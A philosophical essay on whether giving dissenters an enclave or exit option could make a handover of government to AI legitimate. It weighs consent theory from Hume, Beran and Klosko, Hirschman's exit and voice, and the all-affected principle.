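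Premise 2, that those who stay consent, holds only if people know what they are staying for. Nozick observes that groups who want to remake society are shrewd to keep their plan vague, because everyone can then assume the plan is the one they want. Teslo's complaint that concrete accounts of the handover are hard to find therefore counts against premise 2.

It also requires that staying be a real choice. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, a study of Nozick's argument, points out that people may stay in a community because moving to a better one is too hard. Staying shows that they think it the best available only if moving is no burden and nobody is coercing them. That standard is too strict for consent, since a tenant consents to a lease even when he would have preferred a flat he could not afford. Kukathas's standard seems too loose in light of David Hume's reply to Locke that a poor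 peasant with no foreign language and no savings can't be said to choose to stay. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, reply to Kukathas that a right to leave without coercion is not enough, and that people also need the capability to use it. A defender of premise 2 has to settle how much help people would need and how good the enclave would have to be.

Each generation must get to choose again. Locke denies that a parent can bind a child "by any compact whatsoever", and says that children may choose their government when they come of age. Nozick adds that they would have to know about the alternatives, which their home community might prefer to hide. This applies to children inside the enclave as much as to those outside it.

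Premise 3, that those who leave are not subject to the new order, holds only if the AI's power stops at the boundary. When Balkin raised this point about ordinary states, Somin agreed that moving is of little use if the government left behind can still control a person's life. But he was not very worried, because most governments can do little to people outside their territory. There is no reason to expect the same limit on AI systems that run the rest of the world. Balkin also mentioned dangers that people can't escape by moving, such as nuclear weapons and global warming, and Somin accepted that a few problems need a global solution. For people in an enclave, the actions of the AI outside it might be one of those problems.

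Some authority would have to protect the boundary and the right to cross it. Nozick gives that job to a central agency and admits he has nothing new to offer on how to control the agency. Several of the enclave proposals give the job to an AI.

The enclave would also need to be able to keep others out. A community of people who want to live without advanced AI could not last long if anyone were free to bring it in. Graham (2021), in *The right to move and the right to exclude*, criticises Somin for implicitly denying that communities may exclude people. The enclave would need land too. Locke's emigrants could look for land that was "free and unpossessed", and Nozick's rules for acquiring property include a proviso to protect people who arrive after others have taken the land.

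## The objection that leaving must be a fair alternative

David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) disputes premise 2, that people who stay when they could leave have consented. Hume imagines a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. He thinks nobody could seriously say that this man freely consents to the captain's authority by staying on board. He thinks a poor peasant who can't afford to leave his country is in the same position.

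Hume calls consent the "best and most sacred" foundation a government can have, but thinks hardly any government has ever had it. He also thinks staying can express consent only if people believe the matter depends on their choice. His truest example is a foreigner who learns about a country's ruler and laws before settling there. People who stayed at home while AI took over around them would be more like Hume's peasant, especially if they believed the change was inevitable, as Dean Ball says much of the AI industry does.

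Even when people can afford to leave, staying may not show that they freely accept the government. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls compared leaving a country with leaving a church. A woman who loses her faith can leave her church and keep her job, so if she remains a member, she accepts its authority freely. But if she leaves her country, she gives up the society and culture she grew up in. Rawls thought these ties form so early, and are usually so strong, that a right to emigrate can't make her acceptance of the government free in the same way.

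An emigrant also needs somewhere to go. In *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan (1998) calls a right to emigrate "facile" if it comes without a right to enter another country. An enclave would improve on ordinary emigration by guaranteeing refusers a destination. This leaves open how good the destination has to be and whether it matters who made the move necessary.

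### The patient, the defendant and the gunman

Harry Beran's *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987) proposes the nearest thing in political philosophy to an enclave for refusers. Beran held that adults have a right to determine their own political relationships, so nobody can have authority over them without their consent. In his view, people who remain in a state when they come of age accept membership of it, provided they had a way to refuse. He therefore wanted to give them more ways to refuse. Groups living in the same area could secede, and individual dissenters could emigrate or move to a "dissenters' territory".

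Secession would let some people who reject the handover keep their homes. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn explain in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation* that Beran would let a territorial group vote to leave a state, then let a smaller group inside it vote to leave that group, with the smaller group's wishes always prevailing. Suppose that in a country of ten million, six million want a handover and four million don't. A province of two million votes against it by 55 to 45 percent and secedes. A city of 300,000 in that province then votes by 70 to 30 percent to rejoin the AI-run country. Majority rule across the whole country would have put 4 million people under a system they opposed. The province's secession lowers that number to 3.8 million, and the city's lowers it to 3.68 million.

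Further votes would lower it more, and Beran was ready to accept a map full of microstates and detached pockets of land. But some people will always lose the last vote unless single households can secede, an idea he mentioned but didn't pursue. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn also object that somebody has to draw the boundaries of each voting area before the vote.

A supporter of the handover might ask why refusers would want to secede from a well-run world. Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, similarly asks Beran why it should matter who governs a state that already respects everyone's rights. Beran answers that political association has to be voluntary, so a majority that wants to leave needs no further reason. Christopher Wellman, another defender of secession, would allow it only to groups that would not create a less just or less democratic state. If AI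 governed more justly than people do, Wellman's condition might prevent the refusers from leaving, although an AI government would have little standing to object that their state was undemocratic.

People whom secession didn't help would have to accept the government or move. Beran thought that a promise made when facing such a hard choice could still be binding. For example, a patient with a fatal illness dislikes hospitals and had no say in their rules, but has to promise to follow them before a hospital will treat him. Similarly, an innocent woman charged with murder will lose her case unless she promises to pay an expensive lawyer. Beran argued that both promises are binding because being able to make them gives the patient and the defendant an option they would otherwise lack.

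In *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* (1991), the political theorist George Klosko agrees that these promises bind but rejects Beran's explanation. He imagines a gunman who will shoot a woman unless she promises to bring him $10,000 the next day. Being able to promise gives her an extra option too, since she would otherwise die, but she plainly owes him nothing. The difference is that the gunman put his victim in danger to get her promise, whereas the hospital didn't make the patient ill and the lawyer didn't have the defendant charged.

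Klosko calls the missing requirement independence. A promise made to escape a plight binds only if the people who receive it did not create the plight to obtain it. To show this, he changes Beran's first example so that an agent of the hospital infects the patient with a deadly virus that only that hospital can cure. The patient signs away half his income for life in return for treatment, but this promise is no more binding than the one to the gunman.

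A state that tells its citizens to consent or leave fails the same test. Klosko's imaginary citizen, Haddock, was living his life until the state made this demand to get his promise. To account for the help the state has probably given Haddock for years, Klosko uses a baseline, the situation a person is in before anyone intervenes to get a promise out of him. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the state owes Haddock none of its services, and sets the baseline at life without them. The state may therefore threaten to stop helping Haddock, but not to exile him, because exile does him a new harm.

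Klosko discusses Beran's territory for dissenters only in a footnote. He complains that Beran says little about what it would be like, and thinks it has every disadvantage of exile plus the stigma of having to live in such a place. His objection seems right about a territory that dissenters have to move to, but it doesn't apply to proposals like *Sanctuary for Humans*, in which people stay on Earth and the AIs have the rest of the universe.

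### Hobbes's choice

Having ruled out exile, Klosko looks for another way to treat people who refuse to consent. It must not be coercive, but it must be unpleasant enough that nearly everyone will consent. The mildest option comes from the political theorist Michael Walzer, who suggested letting young adults become "resident aliens at home". They would lose their political rights for ever and escape conscription except in emergencies. Klosko thinks too many people would accept this status, since about half of eligible Americans didn't vote in presidential elections. If refusing also freed people from taxes and other duties, those who consented would have to pay for everyone's law and defence.

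A harsher state could shut refusers out of its parks, schools and pension schemes. But it would then have to lower their taxes, because making people pay for services they can't use is a kind of extortion. It would also have to let them set up their own services, which some might come to prefer.

Klosko calls the harshest version "Hobbes's choice", after Thomas Hobbes, who thought life without government would be a war of all against all. People who refuse to consent stay in their homes, but the police ignore their calls. They might have to wear special clothing so officers know not to help them, and criminals would soon learn to recognise it. Almost everyone would consent to avoid this, and the state would only be withholding a service.

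The problem arises when the refusers start to defend themselves. They might form armed groups or strike first against people they fear, which no working state can allow. If the state restrains them, it is doing more than withholding its help, and the choice becomes coercive. If it protects them to make up for the restraint, and makes them pay their share, they have political duties they explicitly refused. Klosko concludes that no reform of this kind can make political obligation rest on consent.

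Distance would partly ease this dilemma for an enclave, since an armed group across the border is easier to tolerate than one next door. But if people in the enclave built an advanced AI, for defense or any other reason, it might threaten everyone outside. The AIs that ran the rest of the world would want to stop them, as the AGI guarding Kh's free galaxy would. Refusers who hate the technology might welcome such a ban. Others would still be under an AI's authority, even after moving to another galaxy.

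### Applying Klosko's test to a handover

Applying Klosko's test requires knowing who receives the promise, which might be a company, a government or the AI system itself. According to Klosko, a promise does not bind if the party who receives it, or the party who is owed what it promises, created the plight in order to get it. Read literally, this leaves a loophole, because developers could create the plight and have a blameless AI collect the promises. But the infected patient would owe nothing even if the hospital sent an innocent doctor to get his signature, so it seems fair to count developers and the system they put in charge as one party.

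The baseline for a fair alternative is what a refuser had before anyone wanted her agreement, which was life in a town governed by human beings, perhaps badly. The reasoning that lets a state withdraw its services would also let an AI withhold its new medicines and cheap energy from people who reject its rule. But the AI didn't provide the town or its elected council, so it can't treat those as benefits to withdraw.

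The enclave must then measure up to that baseline. If refusers keep their town and only miss out on what AI adds, the enclave passes, and their neighbours' agreement can bind. If they have to move to another planet, they lose things that Klosko says no emigrant can take along, such as neighbourhood, culture and family. The new planet may have better houses, but the refusers did not ask for the exchange.

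The last step is to find out why they are worse off. Suppose the AI's makers announce that everyone in a region must accept its authority or leave by the end of the year. The announcement creates the plight and is meant to get agreement from whoever remains. It fails for the same reason as the demand on Haddock, even if the makers built the AI years earlier to cure cancer.

An unannounced handover is harder to judge. Developers might build AI systems to cure diseases and make money, and farms, courts and power grids might come to depend on them so heavily that a town run by people could no longer feed itself. If nobody thought of offering refusers an enclave until then, the developers would have caused the refusers' plight, but not in order to obtain their agreement. Klosko wants to read intention broadly enough to cover actions only loosely connected with the later demand, but he doesn't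 say how loose the connection may be.

Intention probably matters less than he supposes. If a factory carelessly poisoned a village's only well, and a month later offered clean water to anyone who promised never to sue, few people would hold the villagers to their promise, even though the factory hadn't poisoned the well in order to extract it. The legal scholar Janet Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, makes a related objection to Will Kymlicka, who condemns minority groups for restricting their members' rights on purpose but is more lenient about restrictions that are only side effects. She finds it troubling to give intention so much weight when the side effects are predictable. If Ball is right about what the AI industry expects, its companies could hardly claim that they didn't foresee the result.

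Some developers would answer that they are like the hospital, because if other people are about to build a dangerous superintelligence, a careful company that offers protection under its own AI did not cause the danger. Under Klosko's test, this defence would be open to a company that had stayed out of the race to build superintelligence, but not to one that had spent years competing in it and so had helped create the danger.

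Someone can take advantage of a plight he did not cause. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, quotes a later version of Hume's objection by A. John Simmons, who argues that a state may exploit people's vulnerability without exactly coercing them, and that their choice is then not voluntary enough to bind them. An example from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti shows where exploitation might begin. A traveller lost in the desert meets someone who knows the way out. The guide does her no injustice if he simply lets her follow, although she has no alternative, but he does her an injustice if he will lead her out only if she signs a contract to work for him at subsistence wages for ten years. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, doubts that the guide contributes to forcing her, since he didn't get her lost. Bornschein may be right about the word "forcing",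 but it is still hard to believe that she owes the guide ten years' work. Permanent obedience would be a much greater demand.

Hume never says who carried the sleeping man aboard. If the captain did it to gain a passenger, then by Klosko's test the man hasn't consented. If the man's friends did it as a joke, the captain is innocent, and it might be reasonable to make the man follow the safety rules until the ship reaches port, but he still hasn't agreed to live under the captain's authority. Independence is therefore necessary but not sufficient for consent, and what else consent requires depends on what makes a choice voluntary.

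### Rival accounts of a voluntary choice

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that whether a limited choice is voluntary depends on whether the people who limited it had a right to act as they did. He imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and agree on which partners are most desirable. The most attractive couple marry, then the next, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Everyone else's choices left them with only these options, but the others acted within their rights, so Nozick considers the last pair's choice voluntary. He says the same of a worker who must take a bad job or starve. On this view, people who stayed under AI rule because the enclave was dreadful would do so voluntarily, as long as nobody had violated any rights in bringing the situation about.

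The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Nozick's account got the meaning of force wrong. Suppose a villager has always walked across two farms, one where he has a right of way and one where the farmer merely puts up with him. If both farmers build high fences, both force him to go round, although only one of them has wronged him. Nozick's account would also imply that a justly convicted prisoner isn't forced to stay in prison. For Cohen, whether a person is forced depends on whether they have a reasonable or acceptable alternative. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that libertarian defences of the free market depend on Nozick's definition of voluntariness, and that this definition contains fatal mistakes.

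According to Bornschein, Olsaretti herself defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes the alternatives are unacceptable. Whether an alternative is acceptable is a matter of fact, and one that would leave her without food, water or shelter is unacceptable. If she takes a job because she falsely believes she would otherwise starve, her choice is still non-voluntary. But the belief must be her reason for choosing, so someone who would do the same job even if she had other good offers does it voluntarily, although she would starve without it.

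Olsaretti illustrates the difference with two cities. In one, a woman may leave whenever she likes but would die in the surrounding desert. She stays for that reason, so her staying isn't voluntary. In the other, an electric fence keeps everyone in, but the woman who lives there has all she wants and has never wished to go, so she stays voluntarily even though she couldn't leave.

Puryear uses the same idea to defend consent by residence. He borrows Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. The man stays voluntarily because he is happy to be there, whether or not he knows about the lock. Puryear thinks most people in liberal democracies are like this man, and unlike someone who has climbed a tree to escape a flood and is content there only because the alternative is drowning. He guesses that fewer than 10 percent of Americans stay in the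 country only because they can't leave.

This is the best reply to Hume, and it would help justify a handover. Supporters would stay because they wanted to, so a poor enclave wouldn't invalidate their consent. But reluctant people would stay too, and they would look the same from outside. The only reliable way to tell the two groups apart is to offer an alternative good enough that the reluctant would take it. So Puryear's argument doesn't justify offering a poor enclave if the aim is to show that everyone who remains has agreed.

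Puryear also counts people as staying voluntarily if they love the place, whatever they think of its government. In one of his examples, a host announces that any guest who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning. A guest who hears this and stays because she is enjoying the conversation must pay. But the host may set that condition because it is his house. If another guest had announced it, nobody would owe anything. Similarly, a woman who stays in her village for her friends hasn't obviously agreed to AI rule, unless the AI already had some right to make such agreement a condition of living there.

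People's wishes can be the result of interference. Puryear accepts that brainwashing would make staying involuntary, because it bypasses a person's ability to respond to reasons, but he thinks ordinary patriotic schooling falls well short of that. The influence of AI systems might amount to brainwashing, or come close to it, if they could steer people as skilfully as Moravec expected his robot companies to steer customers. Newdick, in *Power and Consent*, points out that if freedom consists in not having one's desires frustrated, the surest way to become free is to have fewer desires. On that definition, a government that could adjust its subjects' desires could make them free without allowing them to leave.

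Olsaretti's account has its own problem. Bornschein argues that if agreements don't bind people who had no acceptable alternative, the very poor can't make enforceable contracts and so would find it much harder to escape poverty. He cites the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who trace the high interest rates that poor borrowers pay in developing countries to unreliable enforcement of contracts. He adds that without cheap credit, it is virtually impossible for the very poor to start businesses. By the same reasoning, desperate refusers couldn't make a binding treaty with the neighboring AIs. But Bornschein notes that an employer can owe wages to a worker who is free to quit at any time. The AIs could likewise be bound to protect the enclave even if its people had made no binding promise in return.

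Having one acceptable alternative is still less than having a good range of them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people are autonomous, or authors of their own lives, only if they have an adequate range of options. He describes a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on, and who can decide when to eat and sleep but nothing more important. He also describes a woman alone on a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Everything she does matters a great deal, but she can think only about staying alive. Neither has an adequate range, because a person needs both small and large choices, and some freedom from the struggle to survive. Raz's standard applies to a whole life, so someone could fall short of it and still make a particular promise voluntarily.

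### Who can actually leave

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin looked at cultural and religious groups that treat women as inferior. Many of these groups allow members to leave, but Okin thought this was much less realistic for women than for men. Girls often get less schooling, which makes it harder to earn a living elsewhere. Early marriage and unequal divorce rules can make it hard to leave before they are old enough to decide. A girl who has always heard that her role is to obey may also lack the confidence to imagine another life. A realistic right of exit would require changing all of these conditions. Even then, Okin argued, the right would be least useful to the women who most needed it, because some would find it unthinkable to leave everything they knew.

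Kukathas rejects such conditions. He holds that how much people lose by leaving doesn't affect their freedom to leave, and he worries about whoever would enforce the conditions. A state strong enough to change how every community educates and marries its daughters could do a great deal of harm, and he would rather put up with many small tyrannies than create one large one. He does think that people who leave need a wider society willing to take them in.

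Supporters of a handover would have trouble using that reply. Kukathas can tolerate harsh communities because there are many of them and no overwhelming power above them, whereas AI systems that ran nearly the whole world would be such a power. Also, a woman who leaves a strict sect enters a large and varied society, while someone who opted out of AI rule would be leaving such a society for a single enclave.

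### What the enclave would have to contain

Kukathas's standard is the easiest to meet. It would require that the enclave have land where people could survive, and that nobody stop refusers from going there or turn them away.

On Nozick's account, the quality of the place offered to people who opt out hardly matters. If the developers acted within their rights, even a frozen moon would be enough. If they violated people's rights, for instance by exposing everyone to a serious risk of death without permission, a comfortable enclave might be fair compensation, but it would not undo the violation.

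To satisfy Cohen and Olsaretti, the enclave would have to supply food, water, shelter and presumably safety from the AIs outside. It would also need room for everyone who might want to come. In another of Cohen's examples, ten people are locked in a room with a key that will let out only one of them. Each is free to take the key and leave as long as none of the others does, but they are not free to all leave. An enclave with places for a million would leave a hundred million refusers in much the same position, even if most of them never applied.

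An alternative would have to be a whole society to meet Raz's standard. A few thousand people on good farmland would have enough to eat, but someone who wanted to be a surgeon, a film director or a member of a small religion might have no way to do so. Kh's planet, with institutions much like those of Earth before AGI, comes closer to meeting the standard than the other proposals in which refusers move. Tegmark's human-only zones might also meet it while they lasted.

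Most of what Okin would want concerns the world outside the enclave. Schools in the AI-run world would have to teach people honestly about life under human government, and somebody would have to pay for the move. A wife would need to be able to leave without her husband, and it would help if she could visit him. Anyone whose family wanted to stay would find it very hard to choose Kh's galaxy, which is too far away for any contact.

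Klosko's test is the most demanding, because it rules out making refusers move in order to get other people's agreement. Refusers would have to be able to stay in their homes under their own governments, develop their own medicine and defend themselves, and the AI could withhold only what it had added. *Sanctuary for Humans* and Bentham's Bulldog come closest to meeting this test, since they leave people where they are, but neither lets individuals choose between human government and AI rule.

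The simplest arrangement that would meet this objection is for supporters of AI rule to move to a territory governed by AI, where nobody else would have to leave home to avoid it. Like Hume's foreigner, they would know who ruled the place and by what laws before they went. Because this is an opt-in, its organisers would have to persuade people to come.

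## The objection that leaving cannot replace a say in the decision

The right to live apart gives people some power over the rules they live under, but none over what happens across the border. If the supporters of AI rule moved to a territory of their own, everyone else could keep their homes and governments but would have no vote on what the AI did there. If it dammed a river that ran through both territories, the people downstream could complain or move, but nobody would have to act on their complaints.

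Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how the power to leave and the power to complain affect each other. It raises two difficulties for the argument that a right to opt out would make the handover to AI legitimate: when some opponents leave, those who stay are weaker, and some harms reach people wherever they go.

### Who leaves first

The book grew out of a puzzle Hirschman encountered in Nigeria. Trucks were taking business from the state railways even on routes where trains should have had the advantage, such as the roughly 800-mile journey for peanuts from the north to the ports. The railways did not improve as they lost customers, although economists generally expect a firm to do so.

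Hirschman argued that exit and voice had both failed. Exit failed because the national treasury covered the railways' losses, so the managers could ignore them. Voice failed because the shippers hurt most by the bad service were the first to switch to trucks, when they might otherwise have pressed the government hard for better trains.

Who leaves first depends on what has gone wrong. When a price rises, a firm first loses the buyers who barely thought the product worth having. When quality falls and a competitor sells a better product at a higher price, the firm may first lose the buyers who care most about quality. In Hirschman's example of a declining state school, the parents who mind most are the first to pay for a private school, and the parents who notice least stay. The parents who leave are also the ones who would have pestered the head teacher and stood for the school board.

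The better the enclave, the stronger the case that people who stay under AI rule chose to, because staying doesn't show agreement when the alternative is bleak. But a good enclave would also attract the most determined opponents of the handover. The milder opponents would then have to resist without them, so the people who stay would have less power to change anything.

People in power have sometimes encouraged opponents to leave. Hirschman cites a Colombian law that paid former presidents their pension in pesos if they lived at home, and the same number of US dollars if they lived abroad. A dollar was worth between five and ten pesos at the time, so a potential troublemaker had a good reason to go. An enclave for people who opt out would also thin out the opposition, even if whoever offered it didn't intend that.

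Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, slows the process down. It is an attachment that keeps people in a declining organisation longer than their own interests would, usually because they hope that they or somebody else can still fix it. While they stay, they complain and organise. Hirschman still wanted exit to be possible, because members who can leave if nothing changes can threaten to do so. He thought organisations recover best when their most demanding members can leave but delay doing so.

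Loyalty could lead a refuser to stay or to leave. A woman attached to her country might stay and argue against the handover there, while one attached to human self-government might see moving to the enclave as the loyal choice. Critics have long complained of this vagueness in Hirschman's theory. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment of his book after fifty years, cites the political theorist Brian Barry, who called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could account for almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that whether to leave and whether to speak up are separate choices, since people can protest as they leave or stay and say nothing.

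Hirschman himself was a young Jewish Berliner when Hitler took power, and he emigrated, as most of his Jewish contemporaries did. Heins (2020) quotes him as writing, in 1974, that those who went left a badly weakened community behind. He knew that protest could no longer have achieved anything there, whoever stayed, but he suspected that *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* had come from "a carefully repressed sense of guilt". His case is a good reason not to blame people who opt out for leaving, since it can be right for each person to leave even when the departures hurt those who remain.

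### A blocking minority that leaves

Imagine a community of 100 people that is deciding, step by step, how much to hand over to an AI. Its constitution allows any third of the members to block a step. Forty members oppose the handover, so they can stop it. Then an enclave opens, and the 15 strongest opponents move there. Of the 85 people who remain, 25 are opponents. That is 29 percent, which is too few to block a step, even though nobody has changed their mind.

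Fewer departures would have been enough. After ten, the opponents are 30 out of 90, exactly a third, and the eleventh departure breaks the block. More generally, if a share p of N people are opposed and a share b can block, the block survives until more than

N(p − b) / (1 − b)

opponents have left. For eight billion people divided in the same proportions, that comes to 800 million, so an enclave with room for slightly more than a tenth of humanity could remove the obstacle to a handover for everybody else. And that assumes the rest stand firm. If five of the 25 remaining opponents came round once the people who used to argue the case had gone, the opposition would fall to 24 percent.

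A supporter of the handover could fairly reply that more people now have what they want. Before the enclave opened, 60 people wanted a handover and couldn't have it, whereas only 25 now live under an arrangement they dislike. But the argument from an opt-out starts from the premise that nobody may rule a person without her consent. Under that premise, it is worse for the 25 to live under a ruler they voted against than it was for the 60 to go without a change they wanted.

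Premise 2, that people who stay have consented, is doubtful for the 25. Some of them may have turned down the enclave because they expected the block to hold. They chose to stay in a community that humans governed, and the others' departure changed what they had chosen. Even the 15 might each have preferred to stay and keep the block. Anyone who suspects that eleven others are about to go has a reason to go too, while the enclave still has room. In the same way, a depositor who thinks her bank is sound may withdraw her money because she doubts that the other depositors think so.

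If the community votes before it opens the enclave, the strongest opponents still take part in the decision. That would work for a single, final vote, but it works less well for a handover in many steps, because each round of departures makes the next step easier to pass.

Another remedy is to let people who leave keep their votes on matters that still concern them. The opponents would then be 40 of the 100 voters wherever they lived. Among the enclave proposals, only *Sanctuary for Humans* comes close to this, because the people it protects are expected to help decide what happens to the rest of the universe.

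### Things that cannot be left behind

Hirschman noticed that leaving works much better for some goods than for others. A driver who gives up on a make of car no longer has to deal with it. But if a parent takes his child out of the state schools, he and his child will still live among the people those schools taught. They will employ some of those people, vote alongside them and perhaps depend on one as a nurse. The parent has stopped contributing to the schools, and by leaving he may have made the education there worse.

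Economists call something a public good if everyone within reach gets it whether or not they pay for it, as with clean air or national defence. Hirschman's point applies equally to public harms. In the late 1960s he watched American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stay in the government. An official who resigned quietly would still have been a citizen of a country at war, so Hirschman thought the real choice was between arguing from inside and arguing from outside. He regretted that so few officials resigned in order to speak out. He also argued that the more damage an organisation can do, the more easily its members persuade themselves that they should stay to prevent something worse.

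Premise 3 is that people who leave are not subject to the new order. An AI could respect this by never giving anyone in the enclave a command, yet still warm the oceans, fill the orbits that the enclave's satellites used or fight a war with another AI. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, discuss a similar example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere from an enormous gun to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate, and others get worse storms. The losers have no vote in Texas, so they send spies, and one of them sends soldiers. An AI that cooled the Earth for the benefit of most of its subjects might ruin an enclave's harvests in the same way, and the enclave would have little hope of stopping it by force.

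Moving farther away reduces people's exposure to what others do, but it also separates them from those who stay behind. Kh's galaxy might be so far away that nothing done elsewhere could ever affect it, but someone who moved there could never again see a sister who stayed behind. An enclave close enough for visits would still be exposed to weather, diseases and wars from outside.

Someone may oppose the handover not for her own sake but because of what she thinks it will do to her grandchildren, to animals or to digital minds that do not yet exist. For her, it is a public harm in Hirschman's sense. Moving to an enclave would let her avoid living that way herself, but it would not stop the handover, which she thinks should not happen at all.

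### When leaving made protest stronger

Hirschman first described exit and voice mainly as alternatives. If leaving relieves discontent, less of it remains to drive protest. East Germany seemed to fit this view for most of its history. West Germany took in any East German who could get there, and the regime sometimes forced its critics into exile. In 1976 it took away the citizenship of the dissident singer Wolf Biermann while he was on tour in the West. Polish and Hungarian dissidents had no other Polish or Hungarian state to move to, and their opposition movements were stronger.

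The events of 1989 did not fit this pattern. That September, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans on holiday in Hungary began to leave for the West in large numbers. Protests in East Germany grew instead of fading. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann reports that crowds in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September, and that more than 300,000 people turned out on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened.

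Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, considered the case against his own model. Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who had seen the demonstrations at close range, had already pointed out that exit and voice had worked together in East Germany. Hirschman went to Leipzig and Dresden in 1992 to talk to participants. Some demonstrators had chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here", and a Berlin newspaper reported in September 1989 that the two groups had marched separately. Activists told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean they were staying although they didn't like it, or could be a warning to the government that "you won't get rid of us".

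Hirschman concluded that the flight and the demonstrations together brought down the East German regime. People who might have left one at a time were leaving in crowds, in front of television cameras, so everyone who stayed could see how many others had had enough. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point when they had few organisations of their own.

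In 2003, Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim used statistics to test the relationship between emigration and protest in different parts of East Germany. They found that emigration went with more protest up to a point, and with less beyond it. Their explanation was that departures show those who remain that discontent is widespread, but also break up the groups of friends and colleagues through which people organise.

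A hypothetical example shows how these effects can produce the curve. Suppose a town has 1,000 discontented people, and the chance that each one who stays will protest rises from zero by one percentage point for every ten who leave. If 100 leave, 10 percent of the remaining 900 protest, which makes 90 people. If 500 leave, half of the remaining 500 protest, which makes 250. If 800 leave, 80 percent of those who stay protest, but only 200 are left, so the protest shrinks to 160.

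Opponents would not necessarily lose their blocking minority when some of them leave. If the first few thousand people to leave for an enclave were well known and their departure shocked everyone else, the opposition at home might grow. In the community of 100, after 15 opponents have left, blocking the decision would take a third of the remaining 85 people, or 29 after rounding up. Only four of the 60 supporters would have to change their minds to restore the block.

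However, people moving to an official enclave would probably send a much weaker signal than those who fled East Germany did. The East German state had forbidden its citizens to leave, so each departure defied it and made it look less in control. If an AI's developers have built the enclave and paid for the journey, people moving there shows only that the arrangement works as the developers promised.

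Many of the people who chanted that they were staying hoped for a reformed and independent East Germany. Instead, the country joined West Germany on 3 October 1990, less than a year after the Wall opened.

### Who should have a say

The idea that people should have a say in what affects them is much older than modern democracy. Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. The modern version, called the all-affected principle, owes most to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle anyone would find for deciding whom a democracy should include. He also saw that it might extend the vote to people in other countries. A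 friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out a circularity in the usual version of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until they know what the decision is, and that depends on who gets to vote. He argued that the only way out is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. In practice, this could mean giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything.

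Goodin's later essay in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) explains why people find this so odd. They are used to voting with their neighbours. Living close together used to be a good sign that people would affect one another often, deeply, in many ways and almost certainly, and those effects were the real reason for deciding things jointly. He suggests that voting with neighbours would still make sense in a place like Japan just before Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853, assuming for simplicity that nothing done there affected outsiders and nothing done outside affected the Japanese. Everyone with a claim to a vote on Japanese affairs would then live in Japan.

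Enclave proposals assume that refusers could live in isolation, as Japan did. They might manage this in Kh's galaxy. If they lived any nearer, Goodin's reasoning would give them a vote on what the AI-run world does to them, though perhaps not on everything it does. He suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federations divide up powers. An enclave on Earth might then have a vote on the atmosphere and on weapons, but not on how its neighbours run their schools. Japan's example is also relevant because its isolation ended when a stronger power decided to end it.

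A defender of enclaves can appeal to a rival rule, the all-subjected principle, under which people should have a vote on the laws that bind them. Premise 3 relies on this idea. If the AI makes no laws for the enclave, the residents are not subject to it and have no claim to a vote, however much its dams and wars affect them. But even under this narrower rule, they would have a claim if the AI stopped them from building AIs of their own, as Kh's guard would. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, also conclude that the principle can't stand alone. They find serious difficulties in the best account they can find of what it is to be subject to a law, and suggest treating the principle as one part of the all-affected principle.

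That principle has its own critics. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's sweeping version is the only coherent one, but argues that this version can't tell people where the boundaries of a democracy should lie, which is what they wanted the principle for. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that those who use the principle to argue for global democracy haven't properly explained what is wrong with affecting people. Perhaps outsiders are entitled only to protection from injury. On that view, the AIs would owe the enclave clean air and peace, and if they provided both, nobody there would need a vote. But somebody has to decide what counts as an injury and whether the benefits excuse it. If the AIs decide, the enclave has to rely entirely on their judgment about whether they have harmed it.

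Nozick gave a well-known counterexample to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Supporters of a handover could say the same about a refuser who wants a veto over how other people live. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, replies that the principle covers only two fundamental interests, a person's ability to direct her own life and to develop her capacities. The suitors have no claim, because a vote for them would override the woman's control of her own life. Warren argues that the more strongly a decision affects these interests, the stronger a person's claim to influence it.

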